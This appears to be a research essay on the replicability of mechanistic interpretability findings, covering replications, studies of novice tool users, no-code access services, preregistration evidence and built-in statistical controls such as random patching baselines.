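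Other people have tested the same line of work. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker version of Lindsey's effect. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found further evidence for a related claim, that models can detect changes to their own activations. However, the models' reports about their internal states were narrow and depended on the wording of the prompt.

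The second team from Second Look repeated work by Stevinson and colleagues on why classifiers are easy to fool. The theory is that a small network squeezes many features into few dimensions, where they interfere with each other, and that attackers exploit the interference. The team confirmed all three main claims but did not reproduce the exact numbers. With ten classes squeezed into five dimensions, the network under attack classified 87.2% of inputs correctly in the original paper, 97.0% with the released code, and 70.5% in the replication. The team had used a stronger attack, with settings that the paper describes but the released code omits. Anyone who only ran the released code would have thought the network much harder to fool than it was.

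### Two explanations, both partly right

Rerunning code can't settle some disagreements, such as the one about how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third. Shuffling five cards is an example, because one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, so a network can learn the complete table of 14,400 pairs.

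Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks represent the elements of a mathematical group as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that networks instead use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both papers had passed peer review and looked credible, although they contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues (2025) then combined the two accounts in one framework. Each turned out to be partly correct, but the two had not been directly comparable because their experimental methods differed.

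As with the tiny XOR network, a shortage of data was not the problem. If a third team had rerun either study with its original methods, it would probably have confirmed that study's explanation. A better account of the network resolved the dispute about two years after the first paper. That is fairly quick, but these networks are tiny and their task has an exact mathematical description. Two partial explanations of a large language model could coexist for much longer. Lan and colleagues use the episode to argue for a shared platform for reviewing such work.

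### Whether there is a failure rate

This evidence is not enough to calculate a replication rate for interpretability research. MechEvalAgent's failure rates and Mechanist's scores measure other things. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples, and Second Look concentrates on influential papers. Those papers may be more reliable than average, or they may have attracted attention because their results were surprising. Even if Second Look's two successes had been a random sample, they would be compatible with a true replication rate as low as 16%.

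The group-operations dispute shows that the definition of a successful replication also matters. Both early papers count as successes if a replication only has to find the same structure in the network, but as failures if the published explanation has to be complete. Psychologists had to make a similar choice, but they could at least apply their definitions to samples of papers from known journals.

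The basic effect appeared again in the feature study and in both Second Look replications, while the exact numbers, the labels or the interpretation often changed. This suggests that interpretability papers are more likely to overstate a real effect than to report one that doesn't exist. But the evidence comes from only a handful of studies, and replicators may prefer to work on results they expect to confirm.

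A proper estimate would be feasible with a random sample of about 100 papers, which would give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points either way. At the student's estimate of 10 to 25 hours per paper, rerunning them would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours, or roughly one researcher's working year. It would probably take longer, because another forum member had spent far more than 25 hours on a single paper.

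## Studies of newcomers, and what wider access brings

None of these reruns compared people who use no-code tools with people who write code. But some researchers have watched people use interpretability tools, including beginners who had never studied a model's internals.

### Philosophy students and the logit lens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens, using Llama-3.1-8B, and then explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of them found behaviour that looked interesting. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, prompted the model with "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The model's answer began with "co", presumably for "copilot", but "steward" had ranked highly in earlier layers.

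The student was rightly "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". "Steward" might reflect a stereotype about women in aviation. But the prompt is close to a request for a job associated with women, so the model might produce the word here without showing that association in ordinary text. To find out, someone would have to test other occupations, reversed pairs and plain sentences.

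Most of the students had little trouble writing a single prompt, but they struggled to design experiments that would test a general claim. One wrote so many variants of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. The workshop used a Python notebook, so some of the difficulty was programming, which a drag-and-drop interface removes, but the interface doesn't help people decide how many prompts they need to test a claim.

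Some students also trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the instructors rather than its output. Several students, the ones who had been most confident beforehand, became less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues see this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

### What the trial of PatchLens could detect

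For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people with no formal AI background through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned 32 of the 61 people in the final analysis to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page that teaches how the parts of a language model fit together. Everyone then took the same 13-question multiple-choice test.

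The PatchLens group got 7.44 questions right on average, and the Transformer Explainer group got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the comparison was inconclusive.

The trial was too small to detect a modest difference. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions, so the trial had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference was at least about 2.2 questions, or 2.8 times the standard error. If the true difference was one question, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 people. The result therefore doesn't show that the two tools teach equally well, though it makes it unlikely that PatchLens teaches much better, at least as measured by this test.

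The test may have favoured Transformer Explainer, because one question depended on the word "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial doesn't use. Leaving out that question reduces the gap to 0.91 questions. Putting back six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their background, reduces it to 0.54.

The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, but the PatchLens group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group 67%. When Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to the same scale as the scores, PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of nine topics and the other group on one. Overconfident users might well publish more false claims, but this is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the conversion arbitrarily treats a rating of 3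 as 50% correct and 15 of the 61 people gave every topic the same rating.

The groups differed most clearly in whether people wrote their own prompts. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The design of the tools explains some of this. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying new ones, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Many PatchLens users kept the form of a tutorial prompt and changed only its content, which is a good habit for an experimenter. One user wrote, "My favorite color is Purple. Wait, what is my favorite color?"

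The trial's test, however, measured what people had learned about language models, such as that they produce text one token at a time. Nobody had to draw a research conclusion. Someone who answered all 13 questions correctly could still publish a false claim about a circuit that someone who answered five might be too cautious to make.

### Programmers misread the tools too

The best evidence of misuse comes from people who can program. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two tools in a Python notebook, either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM). SHAP scores how much each input, such as age or education, raised or lowered a prediction. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each input, so the user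 can see each effect as a curve.

The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. One wasn't sure why income peaked at 38 but decided it made sense because the explanation "clearly shows it".

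Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but not significantly less confident in the explanations or less willing to deploy the model. Across the survey, about two thirds thought the model was ready to deploy. For each type of chart, no more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all.

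People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. GAM users also read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did. Both tools show which inputs affect a prediction. Working out what happens inside a language model is harder, so users of patching tools may do no better.

Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes ten practitioners, most of whom used a new tool successfully but struggled with the concepts behind it.

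*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to study a model of Titanic survival. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the novices did worse.

The two groups made different mistakes. Novices treated SHAP's output as the truth and rarely checked it another way. Experts wrote their own code to test their ideas, but they often skimmed or ignored the charts, and several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or model. Reading the charts carefully may have been enough to score well on this exercise, but it would not have been if the charts had been misleading. The novices had some training in machine learning, and both groups worked in a code notebook,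 so the study did not compare programmers with non-programmers.

No study seems to have compared how often users of no-code tools and people who write code reach false conclusions about a model. Researchers could feasibly run one using small networks compiled from known programs, like the one Miller and colleagues tested, because they would know the right answers. They could measure the effect of the tool by randomly assigning programmers to use either a browser tool or a script. They could also give the browser tool to a third group, of non-programmers. Comparing them with the programmers who used the browser tool would show how much the users' background matters. If 20% of claims were false in one group and 35% in another, a study with about 135 people per group, each making one claim, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

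### The case for access

No-code tools let specialists from other fields study language models, and they may ask questions that programmers wouldn't. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster for neuroscientists, promotes large models as stand-ins for brains, because nobody can record or alter a whole brain's activity in fine detail. It lists research done through the NDIF service on how models encode concepts in several languages, whether they can reason about people's beliefs, and how they process sentences. Neuroscientists also have long experience judging what a lesion can prove, which is useful for experiments that remove parts of a model's circuit.

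Shared services also let people study models they couldn't run themselves. In a European pilot of such a service, a 70-billion-parameter model needed five graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-405B would need at least 17 such cards. Researchers can use the American service for free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. This access matters because the field has mostly studied weaker models. The poster reports a survey of 184 interpretability papers, which found a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, between commonly studied models and the most advanced ones. Findings about the weaker models may not generalise, and researchers can't find out without access to the stronger ones.

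In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report on the European pilot, which ran from May to June 2025. They chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants. Use grew over the six weeks to a peak of more than 700 requests in a day, and activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. But few people replied, and the published percentages could come from as few as six respondents. The researchers mostly used GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion parameters. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally, so offering large models doesn't guarantee that people will study them.

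The pilot required code, but the respondents all gave no-code features the highest rating for potential to help students, non-technical colleagues and collaborators from other fields. They also worried that hiding the complexity could make results less transparent and harder to reproduce. There seem to be no comparable user numbers for the American service. The almost 5,000 circuit graphs on Neuronpedia about two weeks after launch suggest strong demand, though the count doesn't show how many people made them or why.

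A third benefit is that outsiders can check what AI companies say about their models. For example, Hanna and colleagues found Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Gemma-2, which matched an earlier report by Anthropic about its own models. They also found support for Anthropic's claim that a model has separate features for a concept and for the language of the answer. When they suppressed Gemma-2's Spanish features, it continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English. Three of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so this wasn't an independent check, but anyone can now repeat it in a browser on Neuronpedia. The outside team that found the "coffee" feature responding to "coffin" used the same website. OpenAI has also worked with Neuronpedia on a public viewer for one of its small experimental models.

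Earlier software for finding circuits of features required a dataset of prompts and a way to measure success. Hanna and colleagues made a version that is easier for outsiders to use because it needs only one prompt, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits from many prompts into one account of how a model does a task. A user can therefore get a graph in minutes but has no established way to generalize from it.

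Finally, standard software can remove coding errors. Ten more philosophy students tried an early version of PatchLens, and two lost confidence in it when a stray space at the end of a prompt led to misleading output. Lincroft and colleagues changed the software to remove such spaces automatically, which protects every later user. Programmers who write their own scripts each have to discover this problem themselves. But an undetected mistake in shared software affects everyone who uses it, as happened in brain imaging. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors interpretability tools prevent.

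### When more users help

Whether wider access does more good than harm depends on how many false findings newcomers add and how many they help remove. Suppose specialists run the 1,000 tests in the earlier example and get 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of their findings are true.

Now suppose newcomers test another 1,000 ideas. As before, 10% are true and the power is 80%, but the newcomers try several settings, which raises their false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. They add 80 true findings and 135 false ones. The field now has 160 true findings and 180 false ones, so the share of true findings falls to 47%.

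If someone independently checks a fraction $c$ of all these findings, and everyone discards those that fail, the share becomes

$$\frac{160(1 - 0.2c)}{160(1 - 0.2c) + 180(1 - 0.95c)}$$

The 0.2 is the proportion of true findings that a check with 80% power wrongly rejects, and the 0.95 is the proportion of false findings that a check with a 5% false-alarm rate catches. The share of findings that are true returns to its original 64% when $c$ is about 0.59. The field then has about 141 true findings, up from 80 before the newcomers arrived.

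Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Newcomers' ideas that are true | Newcomers' false-alarm rate | Share of findings true without checks | Findings to check to get back to 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 64% | None |
| 10% | 15% | 47% | 59% |
| 10% | 30% | 34% | 80% |
| 2% | 15% | 33% | 80% |
| 25% | 15% | 64% | None |

Newcomers' good ideas can make up for careless analysis. If a quarter of their ideas are true, perhaps because they know a lot about grammar or the brain, they can have three times the specialists' false-alarm rate without making the literature less reliable. The same false-alarm rate harms reliability much more if they click on features at random.

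The quality of the checks matters even more. In the main example, if a check catches only half of the false findings, checking every finding raises the share of true ones to only 59%. The share can return to 64% only if checks catch at least 60% of the false findings. Someone who reruns the same prompts with the same default settings will probably catch far fewer. Even with good checks, if half of the failed checks go unreported, checking every finding raises the share to only 60%.

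The share of true findings may also be the wrong target. Without any checks, the newcomers in the main example add 80 true findings and 135 false ones. That is still a net gain if the harm from a false finding is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a true one. This seems plausible for exploratory work, where a false lead wastes someone's afternoon, but much less plausible when a company relies on the finding to decide whether a model is safe.

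The example assumes that nobody checks the existing literature. If specialists already check some of their own findings, newcomers have a higher standard to match. Checking 59% of the 340 findings would still take only about 200 checks, which newcomers could complete by spending one experiment in six on someone else's claim. But only a handful of such checks of interpretability papers exist so far, and the tools make it at least as easy to produce new claims as to check old ones.

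## Preregistration: what it has achieved and where it would fit

Checks of this kind remove false findings after publication. Preregistration is meant to prevent some of them. Before seeing the results, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, design and analysis, and deposits this plan with a registry that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. For the patching tool with 24 combinations of settings, a plan that names just one combination lowers the chance of a false alarm for an irrelevant component from as much as 71% to 5%. That combination may still be a poor choice, and a plan that leaves the settings open offers no protection.

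In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the research plan before the experiment takes place. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this removes a major reason to hide a negative result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

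### Positive results with and without a plan

Registered reports in psychology report negative results far more often than ordinary papers do. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An excess of positive results*, compared all 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some registered reports are replications, which may be more likely to produce negative results, but excluding them raised the registered reports' figure only to 50%.

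For ordinary preregistration, the differences are smaller:

| Field | What counts as positive | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Each tested result | 69% | 68% |
| Sports science | Data fully support the hypothesis | 46% | 57% |
| Brain and behaviour | At least one significant link | 81% | 97% |

The psychology figures come from 193 preregistered studies, none of them registered reports, and 193 studies without preregistration, matched by topic and year. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and their authors more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). But the table's percentage for preregistered studies covers only results that matched a registered hypothesis, while the percentage for the other studies covers nearly every result in the paper. The similarity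 between 69% and 68% is therefore weak evidence that preregistration has no effect.

The brain research figures, from *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (2026), rest on only 26 preregistered studies out of 515. The sports science figures come from *The Uptake of Preregistration* by Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), which covers 2,006 articles. They also found that 93 of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered either a different hypothesis or none, which is one reason the difference is so small.

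Economists have tested whether a detailed plan works better than a vague one. They can register a trial without saying how they will analyze it, and about half do. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 randomised trials in leading journals. If researchers nudge their results past the 5% significance threshold, too many results will be barely significant and too few will narrowly miss. Near that threshold, the share of significant results was about the same in preregistered trials as in others. Among the 83 preregistered trials, however, the share was about 10 percentage points lower in the 44 with an analysis plan than in the rest.

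This is the best evidence that detail matters, but it has weaknesses. Trials with a plan did no better than unregistered trials, so the unusual group may be those registered without a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered it any time before it ended, when some may already have seen early data. They had not preregistered the comparison between trials with and without a plan, which they label exploratory.

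### Who chooses to preregister

In all these comparisons, researchers decided for themselves whether to preregister. Suppose that careful researchers get positive results 50% of the time and careless researchers 90%, and that preregistration changes nothing. If careful researchers write 80% of the preregistered papers but only 30% of the others, 58% of the preregistered papers would report positive results, compared with 78% of the others. The 20-point gap would come entirely from who chose to preregister.

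Self-selection can also hide a real benefit of preregistration. People may preregister the hypotheses they are surest of, which would raise the share of positive results. Larger samples would raise it too, because they detect more true effects. Registered reports may instead attract hypotheses that researchers doubt, since a guarantee of publication matters most to someone who expects a negative result. Some of the gap between 44% and 96% could therefore reflect which questions researchers chose to test.

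*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated pairs of papers drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. About half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal, which makes the comparison a little more informative. The raters thought the registered reports had much more rigorous methods and were no less creative, but ratings can't show whether the findings are true.

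Requiring everyone to preregister avoids most of the self-selection. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a comparison of clinical trials in which significant results became less common after registration became compulsory in 2000, though other things about medical research could have changed too. Maziarz concludes that preregistration probably reduces publication bias and makes p-hacking harder, but that the evidence on the size of these effects is mixed. For instance, reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments leave out at least one hypothesis from the plan.

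### Choosing the answer in the plan

Maziarz's main objection would apply even if everyone wrote a perfect plan and followed it. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. A researcher can therefore preregister whichever defensible design seems likely to give a new answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". A drug company, for example, might register a trial that admits only the patients most likely to benefit. Each paper would be honest, but the field would accumulate preregistered studies that contradict each other.

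In activation patching, a researcher who has read Zhang and Nanda's comparison of metrics can preregister the one that suits their argument without running any experiments.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a public plan at least shows readers which metric the researcher committed to. But a plan with a single analysis can't show whether the conclusion depends on that analysis. To check this, a researcher can preregister several metrics and promise to report them all. Maziarz also suggests multiverse analysis.

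### Experiments that take seconds

The strongest reason to doubt that preregistration suits research on model internals is that researchers can easily get their results before they register a plan. GPT-2 runs on an ordinary laptop, so someone could try all 24 combinations, pick the most impressive one and then register it as a prediction. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting anyone can't already know the results.

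Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) make the same point about natural language processing in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. In a clinical trial, the plan has to exist before the first patient receives treatment, but they see no such clear line when researchers reuse public data. The paper is partly a dialogue, and one reply in it is that preregistration should push people to create new test data.

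For a patching study, a colleague could write new prompts and keep them private until the plan is published. This protects against flukes in the original prompts, but much less against a favourable choice of settings, because interpretability results have so little sampling noise. The metric that looked most impressive on 100 landmarks in a private trial will probably look just as impressive on another 100, so the researcher can register it with little risk.

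Testing on a model released after the plan was registered is stricter, since nobody outside the company that made the model could have tried the experiment on it beforehand. But if the result fails on the new model, the original claim may still be true of the old one.

Researchers can also tie the random choices in an experiment to the registered plan. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that detects conflicts between Chinese laws, set its random seeds using the registered file's hash, a digital fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so nobody could choose favourable seeds directly. Someone could still edit the file repeatedly until it produced a favourable seed, but that would be deliberate fraud, and most forking paths are not deliberate.

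A time-stamped log of every run would expose private trials, provided the user can't edit it. Many current plans don't meet that standard, including two from papers that aren't about model internals. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the predictions were in dated files in the project's own repository. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is in a repository that is not yet public, and two earlier studies had already shown which pattern to expect. Both papers disclose these facts, but readers have to trust the dates. Even a log on an independent server would miss a trial run on someone's laptop.

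None of these replies makes a secret trial impossible. Registered reports would weaken the motive for one, but researchers would have to wait for reviewers before running an experiment that may take only an afternoon.

### Leaving room for exploration

Much interpretability research starts without a hypothesis, when someone explores a model and notices something odd. Søgaard and colleagues cite a project on a multilingual version of BERT that found knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure. They doubt that the researchers could have known in advance which features of the languages would matter. They also worry that if preregistration comes to be seen as a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students away from exploratory work.

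Requiring a plan for every experiment would be a mistake. The usual proposal is to require one only for confirmatory claims, which a researcher presents as tested and not just observed. A student who finds "steward" in a middle layer can publish the observation as exploratory. If she then claims that the model associates women with that job, she needs to preregister a plan and test the claim on new prompts.

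Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where a false positive could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal applications. They argue that language technology needs it less than medicine does because others can repeat experiments quickly and correct mistakes. Interpretability researchers can also repeat experiments quickly, but they have rarely done so. Still, limiting the requirement to high-stakes claims makes sense. Preregistration matters much more for a claim that a probe detects deception reliably enough to monitor a deployed model than for a claim about how GPT-2 completes acronyms.

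Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a form that allows exploration. Before training a model, the researcher fills in the first half, stating the question, the data and the measure of success. The researcher can then train and tune as many times as they like. Before opening the test data, they fill in the second half, recording the final model and any changes to the first half. The form would suit probes well, because a probe is a predictive model.

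They watched six doctoral students use the form for the task of predicting depression in teenagers from a survey. Several had to be reminded to choose one option instead of listing possibilities. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data. Filling in a form evidently doesn't teach people why they must not do this, so beginners using a no-code tool would also need some instruction.

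### Early attempts

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the NeurIPS conference held workshops in 2020 and 2021 for papers without results. As NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* explains, reviewers judged the argument and experimental protocol, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. By early 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the workshops had changed practice. *TypedCSIP* still describes preregistration as uncommon in language research.

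Some interpretability researchers now preregister anyway. Mahale's multiverse study of circuits is a useful model of procedure:

1. Mahale fixed the thresholds for success and failure and tagged the plan in a public code repository before the main run.
2. Mahale drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither could be written up as a surprise.
3. The rules for excluding data were fixed before any circuit existed. When one method crashed every time, Mahale reported the failure and did not repair the code.
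4. Every departure from the plan went into a file that allowed additions but no deletions, with the date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

Mahale set the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August, which shows how little time separates a plan from its results in this field. Mahale disclosed that a small trial run came before the plan.

The plan did not prevent the problem with circuit size. Its main measures pooled large and small circuits, which made real circuits look less stable than random ones. Comparing circuits of equal size showed the reverse. Mahale reported both comparisons, so readers can see which one was planned and judge which is fairer.

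Other projects have tried different safeguards. The code for *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on networks that model fluids, blocked access to some of the test data unless the plan was on record and unaltered. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on the automatic scoring of feature labels, lists the analyses that its authors had not preregistered. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) classifies every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and its authors left three trained networks unexamined for a later replication.

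Some of these plans led to unwelcome results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of features in Gemma and found the reverse. Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, which would have passed the usual 5% threshold but missed the stricter one they had preregistered. These cases show that a plan can constrain its authors, but not how often it does, because the people who volunteer to preregister are probably the ones who least need to. All these interpretability projects, except possibly Luo and colleagues', kept the plan with their own code, and none describes an outside review of it before the experiment.

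### A plan for one patching study

Suppose a researcher has explored 20 pairs of landmarks in a browser and now wants to claim that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a landmark's city available at the last token of its name by layer 20. A plan could fit on one page:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Earlier runs | List all of them, including the 20 pairs that suggested layer 20 |
| Model | Exact version of the weights and software |
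| Prompts | 100 new pairs of landmarks, each in five wordings, which a colleague keeps until the plan is public |
| Exclusions | Drop a pair if the model names either city wrongly without a patch, and report how many |
| Patch | Copy the activation at the last token of the name from the clean run to the corrupted run, at layer 20 only |
| Main metric | Rescaled logit difference, averaged separately for each wording |
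| Success | An average of at least 0.75 in at least four of the five wordings |
| Control | The same patch from a landmark in a third city, which must score at least 0.2 lower |
| Second metric | Probability of the clean run's city, reported whatever it shows |
| Changes | A dated list, noting whether each came before or after the results |

The threshold of 0.75 matters because a patch that erased Rome without supplying Paris could still have an effect of 0.5, by bringing the logit difference to 0, halfway between the corrupted and clean runs in the earlier example. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing a result of 0.55 might easily call that a success. The control, an activation from a landmark in Berlin, tests for the same problem because it should remove Rome but not add Paris.

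A hundred pairs should be enough. If the effects vary as much as those Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, the standard error for each wording will be about 5% of the mean.

The researcher can still patch the other 79 layers and report the results. If layer 20 averages 0.6 and layer 24 averages 0.9, the registered claim has failed, and the effect at layer 24 is a hypothesis to test under the next plan.

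## Controls and records built into the tool

Preregistration helps only when researchers choose to do it, but a tool can apply other safeguards to every experiment. It could run random controls by default, test a patch on many prompts, attach an uncertainty interval, log every attempt, export a script and display a warning beside the result. The best evidence on whether such features change what researchers publish comes from psychology, where some journals have used an automatic error checker for years.

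### An automatic checker in psychology journals

Statcheck is a free program that looks for inconsistent numbers in a paper. Suppose an author reports a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 2.00 and a p-value below 0.05. The first two numbers determine the p-value, which should be 0.055. Statcheck extracts the numbers, recalculates the p-value and flags the mismatch, since the result reported as significant is not significant when recalculated.

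Such contradictions are common. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, ran statcheck on 13,065 articles, 6,268 of which contained tests it could read. Of those 6,268, 49% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12% had one on the wrong side of the significance threshold. Of the errors that crossed the threshold, 68% made a non-significant result appear significant. They also read a sample of these errors in context. In 132 of the 155 cases they could interpret, the article's conclusion rested on the wrong p-value, so most were not just typing slips.

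Nuijten and Wicherts's *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) tested whether journals could prevent these errors by adding statcheck to peer review. It compared two journals that had done so, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The preregistered study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Errors fell more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, including errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant. The paper's summary calls the decline "considerably steeper" but gives no figure.

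The comparison journals show that a general improvement across psychology can't fully explain the result. But journals weren't randomly assigned to use statcheck, and editors who adopt it may tighten other rules at the same time. Nuijten and Wicherts call their evidence preliminary. They also measured errors with statcheck, so the study can't show whether the analyses behind the numbers improved.

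An open-data policy alone seems to have done less. The *Journal of Memory and Language* introduced one in 2018, and Etemady and Roettger saw no clear change in its error rate. This is only one journal, but it suggests that making errors easier to find doesn't help much unless a person or program looks for them. The publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on every accepted research article since 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

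### Whether a new default changes what people do

There is much less evidence about defaults. The t-test is a good case, because statisticians disagree about which version software should run. Student's t-test, the classic comparison of two averages, assumes that both groups vary equally. Welch's version uses a separate variance for each group:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

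Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its size. Suppose two groups have the same true average, but the group of 10 people has twice the standard deviation of the group of 40. Student's test then gives a false positive about 18% of the time, and Welch's about 5%.

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) argue in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* that psychological data seldom have equal variances. According to a blog post about their paper, *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, researchers lose nothing by using Welch's test when the variances are equal.

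Others think Welch's test is the wrong default. In *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"*, De Winter finds it implausible that two groups would differ in variance but have exactly the same average. He urges caution about software that favours Welch's test.

R uses Welch's t-test by default. In 2024, a user wrote to an R mailing list that he "hadn't really noticed" this, in a message titled *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*. He objected to the default, citing his own paper on how Welch's test can produce misleadingly low p-values. A default can thus determine someone's analysis without their knowledge. In jamovi, a free menu-driven package, users can select Welch's test as an option, according to Navarro and Foxcroft's textbook. Researchers could compare papers by users of R, jamovi and JASP, a similar package, to see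 how much the default matters, but no such study seems to exist.

Brain imaging shows that a field can adopt a safeguard quickly. In an earlier sample of 241 papers, about 40% did not report correcting for the number of voxels tested. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, examined 388 papers from 2017 and found that only 4.4% lacked a correction for multiple comparisons. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, and the figures don't show how much the software contributed to the change. Other possible causes include journal guidelines and the field's years of debate about false positives.

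### A random control for every patch

Suppose a user copies the Eiffel Tower's activation onto the Colosseum's and gets an effect of 0.75. The untrained networks and random directions described earlier show why that number needs a comparison. A tool could supply one automatically:

1. It draws 99 activations from the same layer, each at the last token of another landmark's name. None of these landmarks is in Paris or Rome.
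2. It patches each activation into the same place in the Colosseum prompt and calculates the effect in the same way, as movement from "Rome" towards "Paris".
3. It counts the controls whose effect is at least as large as the real one. If there are $k$ of them, it displays

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{99 + 1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 1/100, which occurs when the real patch scores higher than every control. A control that only erases Rome can score 0.5. A real effect of 0.75 would therefore rank above most of the controls, but an effect of 0.45 would not, even though it looks sizable on a heatmap.

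The tool then repeats the test on 50 pairs of landmarks. If the real patch ranks first in 46 of them, the success rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 97%. With a single successful pair, the interval runs from about 3% to 100%, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about other landmarks.

The tool should display this rate as well as a combined p-value. If the real patch were no different from the controls, it would rank first in four or more of 50 independent pairs only about 0.2% of the time. Four first places would therefore be highly significant, even though the patch did not rank first in the other 46 pairs.

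Controls make the experiment much more expensive. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 12 tokens, and assuming 0.05 seconds per patched run, the costs are:

| Test | Patched runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep on one pair | 384 | 19 seconds |
| Full sweep on 50 pairs | 19,200 | 16 minutes |
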